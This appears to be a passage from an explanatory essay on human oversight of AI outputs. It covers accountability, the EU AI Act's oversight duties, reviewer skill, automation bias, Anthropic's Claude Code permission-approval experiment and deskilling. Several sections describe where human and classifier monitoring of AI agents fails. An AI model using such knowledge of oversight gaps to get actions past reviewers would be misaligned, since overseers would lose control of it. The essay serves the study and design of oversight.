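The organisation can save work in step 5 by settling only the claims on which the analyst and the rule gave different answers, since claims on which they agreed can't affect the comparison. It should still check a random sample of the agreed claims for shared errors.

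The outcomes used to check a claim must not depend on the analyst's verdict. If her memo warns doctors against a drug combination, few patients will take it, and the hospital won't learn whether it was dangerous. Researchers have the same problem with defendants whom judges have jailed, because they can't observe what those defendants would have done if released. Studies from other hospitals would be a better check.

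A good record is also evidence of reliability only for the kind of claim it covers. An analyst who reliably catches misreported papers may be no better than the panel at deciding whether a drug caused the bleeding. No record of this type can show whether her moral judgements are right.

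## Responsibility, workload and skill when a person has the last word

If the organisation keeps such a record and finds that the analyst is slightly less accurate than a majority vote of her four models, it might still want her verdict to stand. Premise 5 of the argument for trusting her, that someone answerable must have the last word, doesn't depend on her accuracy. But if the vote is right on 160 of 200 claims and the analyst on 157, letting her verdict stand means accepting three more errors.

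### Why a person might decide anyway

When a decision harms a patient, someone has to answer for it. The analyst can explain to the family why she wrote the memo, admit a mistake and lose her job over it. A model can write an explanation or an apology, but it has nothing to lose. According to *Better Together* (Corrêa, 2025), one of the main claims for human oversight in EU law is that giving the task to a natural person creates accountability.

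A person who makes the final decision can also listen to objections. Suppose a hospital stops prescribing the two drugs together, and a patient protests that the alternative makes her too dizzy to work. A doctor with the authority to make an exception can consider her objection, whereas a voting rule can account for it only if somebody foresaw it.

The case for human authority is strongest when the decision is about goals. For example, whether pain relief is worth a small risk of serious bleeding depends on what people value. Even if models estimate that risk better than any doctor, their accuracy is no special reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable.

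All of this supports human authority, but a person doesn't have to decide every case. A hospital can take responsibility for the results of a voting rule and let patients who object appeal to a doctor. If 2% of patients appeal, spending an hour on each appeal takes the doctor the same total time as spending 72 seconds on every case. The hospital can also decide in advance how many needless warnings it will accept to avoid one missed bleed.

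In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 such policies. He concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms do. He proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve these justifications before an agency could adopt the algorithm.

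Appeals don't protect everyone. A patient who bleeds may never learn that the memo existed, and an appeal after a death comes too late. The case for having a person check before anyone acts is stronger for such harms. But that person protects the patient only if she can spot the error, so in these cases the argument for human authority does depend on premises 2 and 3.

### Blame without control

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, questions the assumption, common among US policymakers, that accountability stays intact as long as a person reviews the output. Accountability can fail, for example, when the wrong person gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator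 takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so operators inferred it from the level in another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

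The operators made the accident worse, and newspapers blamed human error. But managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the designers had left out the display the operators needed.

The operators could overrule the safety system, and did, but they lacked the information to do it well. An analyst who receives only a council's merged draft is in a similar position. She can reject the draft, but if the chair model left out the fourth model's objection, she has no particular reason to. If a patient then bleeds, her name is on the memo. Elish's examples are well-known accidents in which operators took much of the blame, so the examples illustrate how this happens but can't show how often.

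### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act tries to give overseers some of the power and information they need. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so it may not apply to an analyst who consults general chatbots. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable the people who oversee such a system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

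- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

The organisation that uses the system has duties too. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

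None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate. These dates reflect the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act.

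People can be aware of automation bias without resisting it. Participants in the coding experiment fixed only 39% of the silent defects, even though they had read a warning about them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily check requirements about automation bias. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but to test whether overseers follow wrong advice, she would have to plant some and count how often they accept it.

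Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The reason given in the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match can do great harm in those areas.

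A second reviewer helps less if the two make the same mistakes, as models often do. Both reviewers look at the same two photographs, and a resemblance that fools one may well fool the other. Adding a second reviewer also leads to more correct matches being rejected. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of correct matches, the pair will reject 19%.

### Who is fit to review

The result also depends on who the two reviewers are. In a study described in CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), David Dobolyi and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test and compared people's judgements of how similar faces looked with those of six facial-recognition systems. Ability varied widely. The highest scorers tended to agree most with the algorithms, which Dobolyi says perform about as well as these people do. An average reviewer may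 therefore be worse than the system she is checking. Dobolyi concludes that organisations should measure how good a person is at the task, just as they would with an AI model.

That is sensible advice, but a high score on a face test may not be enough. A reviewer improves on a system only by being right where it is wrong. If the best reviewers see faces much as the algorithms do, they may make some of the same mistakes. The study compared similarity judgements and didn't measure how many false matches people caught, so it doesn't show whether they do. An organisation could find out by giving candidates a set of the system's own matches, including some false ones, and seeing which they reject. The set should include faces of different races, because agreement between people and algorithms sometimes differed for Black and white faces, and the pattern varied by system.

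A degree in pharmacology is a reason to expect that an analyst can catch a false claim about bleeding, but her score on a test with twenty true and twenty false claims would be better evidence.

### What volume does to review

Even a capable reviewer needs enough time to check each claim. An analyst who receives 200 claims a day and spends three minutes on each needs ten hours. If she has only six, she can spend 1.8 minutes per claim, which is enough to read it but rarely enough to open a source.

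Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day to approve 200 claims, and a proper check takes ten minutes. She can check 36 claims and has to accept the other 164 unchecked. If the panel of models is wrong on 5% of claims, there are ten errors a day, and checking 36 claims at random will catch about two. If she uses disagreement between the models to choose which claims to check, she might catch six. Either way, her approval looks the same on the claims she checked and the ones she didn't.

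Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, can ask the user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer might approve just as many, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The table compares the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts commands into safe and risky) decides instead of the user.

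| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%. Requiring both to approve each command would have caught 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

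Anthropic published these figures to justify a change to its own product, and the experiment favours the classifier in some ways. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to protect. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and the classifier each blocked, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100%. Still, only a very large bias could account for the whole gap between 13.6% and 89.0%.

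People approve some things less readily. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. They often reject a plan only because they wanted something else, so this figure doesn't measure how well people detect errors. But it suggests that people pay attention when a question is about their own aims, and that one question about a plan may be a better use of their time than fifty about individual commands.

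Many users also set their tools to skip some or all approval requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on another Anthropic study, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and more experienced users gave the tool more freedom. The experienced users may have learned that the tool deserved more trust, or they may have grown tired of the requests.

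Anthropic's auto mode moves most individual decisions from the user to a software classifier but leaves the user some control over the rules. Users can specify kinds of action that the classifier must never allow, and can switch back to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

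The fall from 17% to 5% happened within single sessions, so it probably reflects declining attention, which might recover after a night's sleep. Mitchell and colleagues worry about a more lasting loss, of the kind Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. Overseeing an AI agent requires knowledge of the subject, awareness of what the system is doing and a habit of critical thinking. People maintain these by doing the work that agents now take over, so they end up least prepared for the rare, difficult cases in which oversight matters most.

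Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread to the models. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on what users approve. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder. They present this feedback loop as a risk and don't claim to have measured it.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker than the argument for it. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. But someone who gets help with an essay has less to do, so the result doesn't show that they would later write worse without help.

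A study of colonoscopy, which doctors use to look for bowel growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer, gives more direct evidence. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI for detecting growths. They compared only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

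A fall of six points is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may have causes other than lost skill. The patients before and after were different people, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The centres were also busier afterwards, so tiredness could explain part of the fall. Three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. Doctors who were used to seeing the AI mark suspicious spots may have looked less carefully when it was off, a bad habit that is perhaps easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

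It is also unclear how far the result applies to the analyst. Spotting a growth on a moving video is a perceptual skill, while checking a citation mostly means opening the paper and reading it. She could still notice that a study was done on rats even if she had forgotten much of her pharmacology.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. They also think agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. These are fair reasons to doubt that people will adapt automatically, but they don't rule out people keeping their skills if an organisation makes them practise.

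### What an organisation can do

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, but most have not yet been tested in this setting.

An organisation can plant known errors in the AI's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. This measures her performance directly, as Anthropic's experiment did for its testers, and helps estimate how many real errors she misses. Suppose the analyst catches 12 of 20 planted errors in a month, along with 30 real ones. If the real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, she caught about 60% of them, so there were about 50 and she missed about 20. The estimate is rough, because with only 20 planted errors her true detection rate could be from about 36% to 81%. Somebody also has to make sure that the planted errors never reach a doctor.

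Planted errors may improve vigilance as well as measure it. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people who searched pictures for tools missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airports use software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage, partly to keep screeners alert. But people who expect more errors may also see more errors that aren't there, so an organisation should count how many right answers reviewers reject as well as how many planted errors they catch. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to score well without reviewing any better.

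Rotation could help with both tiredness and loss of skill. Detection declined over Anthropic's sessions, which is a reason to try breaks and changes of task, although the experiment didn't test whether detection recovered after a break. Regular work without AI could help the analyst keep her skills. If she is less accurate alone, she could practise on old questions with known answers, rather than on current patients' cases. This would also give her the feedback that her daily work lacks.

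Sampling audits have the clearest rationale, because a random check can find an error that all the models and the analyst share. A colleague who rechecks ten accepted claims a day, at ten minutes each, spends 100 minutes a day and checks 200 claims in twenty working days. If 4% of accepted claims are wrong, the audit should find about eight errors in that time. It finds most of them too late to stop the memo, so its main use is to show whether the arrangement as a whole can be trusted. The colleague should reach a verdict before seeing the analyst's.

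The right to override is of little use if the person who has it risks too much by using it. Suppose the analyst's manager blames her four times as heavily for wrongly overruling the panel as for wrongly agreeing with it. To minimise her expected blame, she should overrule the panel only when she is more than 80% sure that it is wrong. If she is 70% sure, she will go along with the panel, although overruling it would be right seven times out of ten. Conversely, if she is blamed only when a patient bleeds, she will warn against almost everything.

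Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage scrutiny, rewarding good oversight, and making sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving the AI's output. The analyst's manager could judge her by whether she made a reasonable check, both when she agrees with the AI and when she overrides it. She would then face no penalty for an override based on a paper she had read, even if the paper later turned out to be wrong. The manager should still record how her overrides turn out, since most of the bail judges who used their right to overrule an algorithm did worse than it did.
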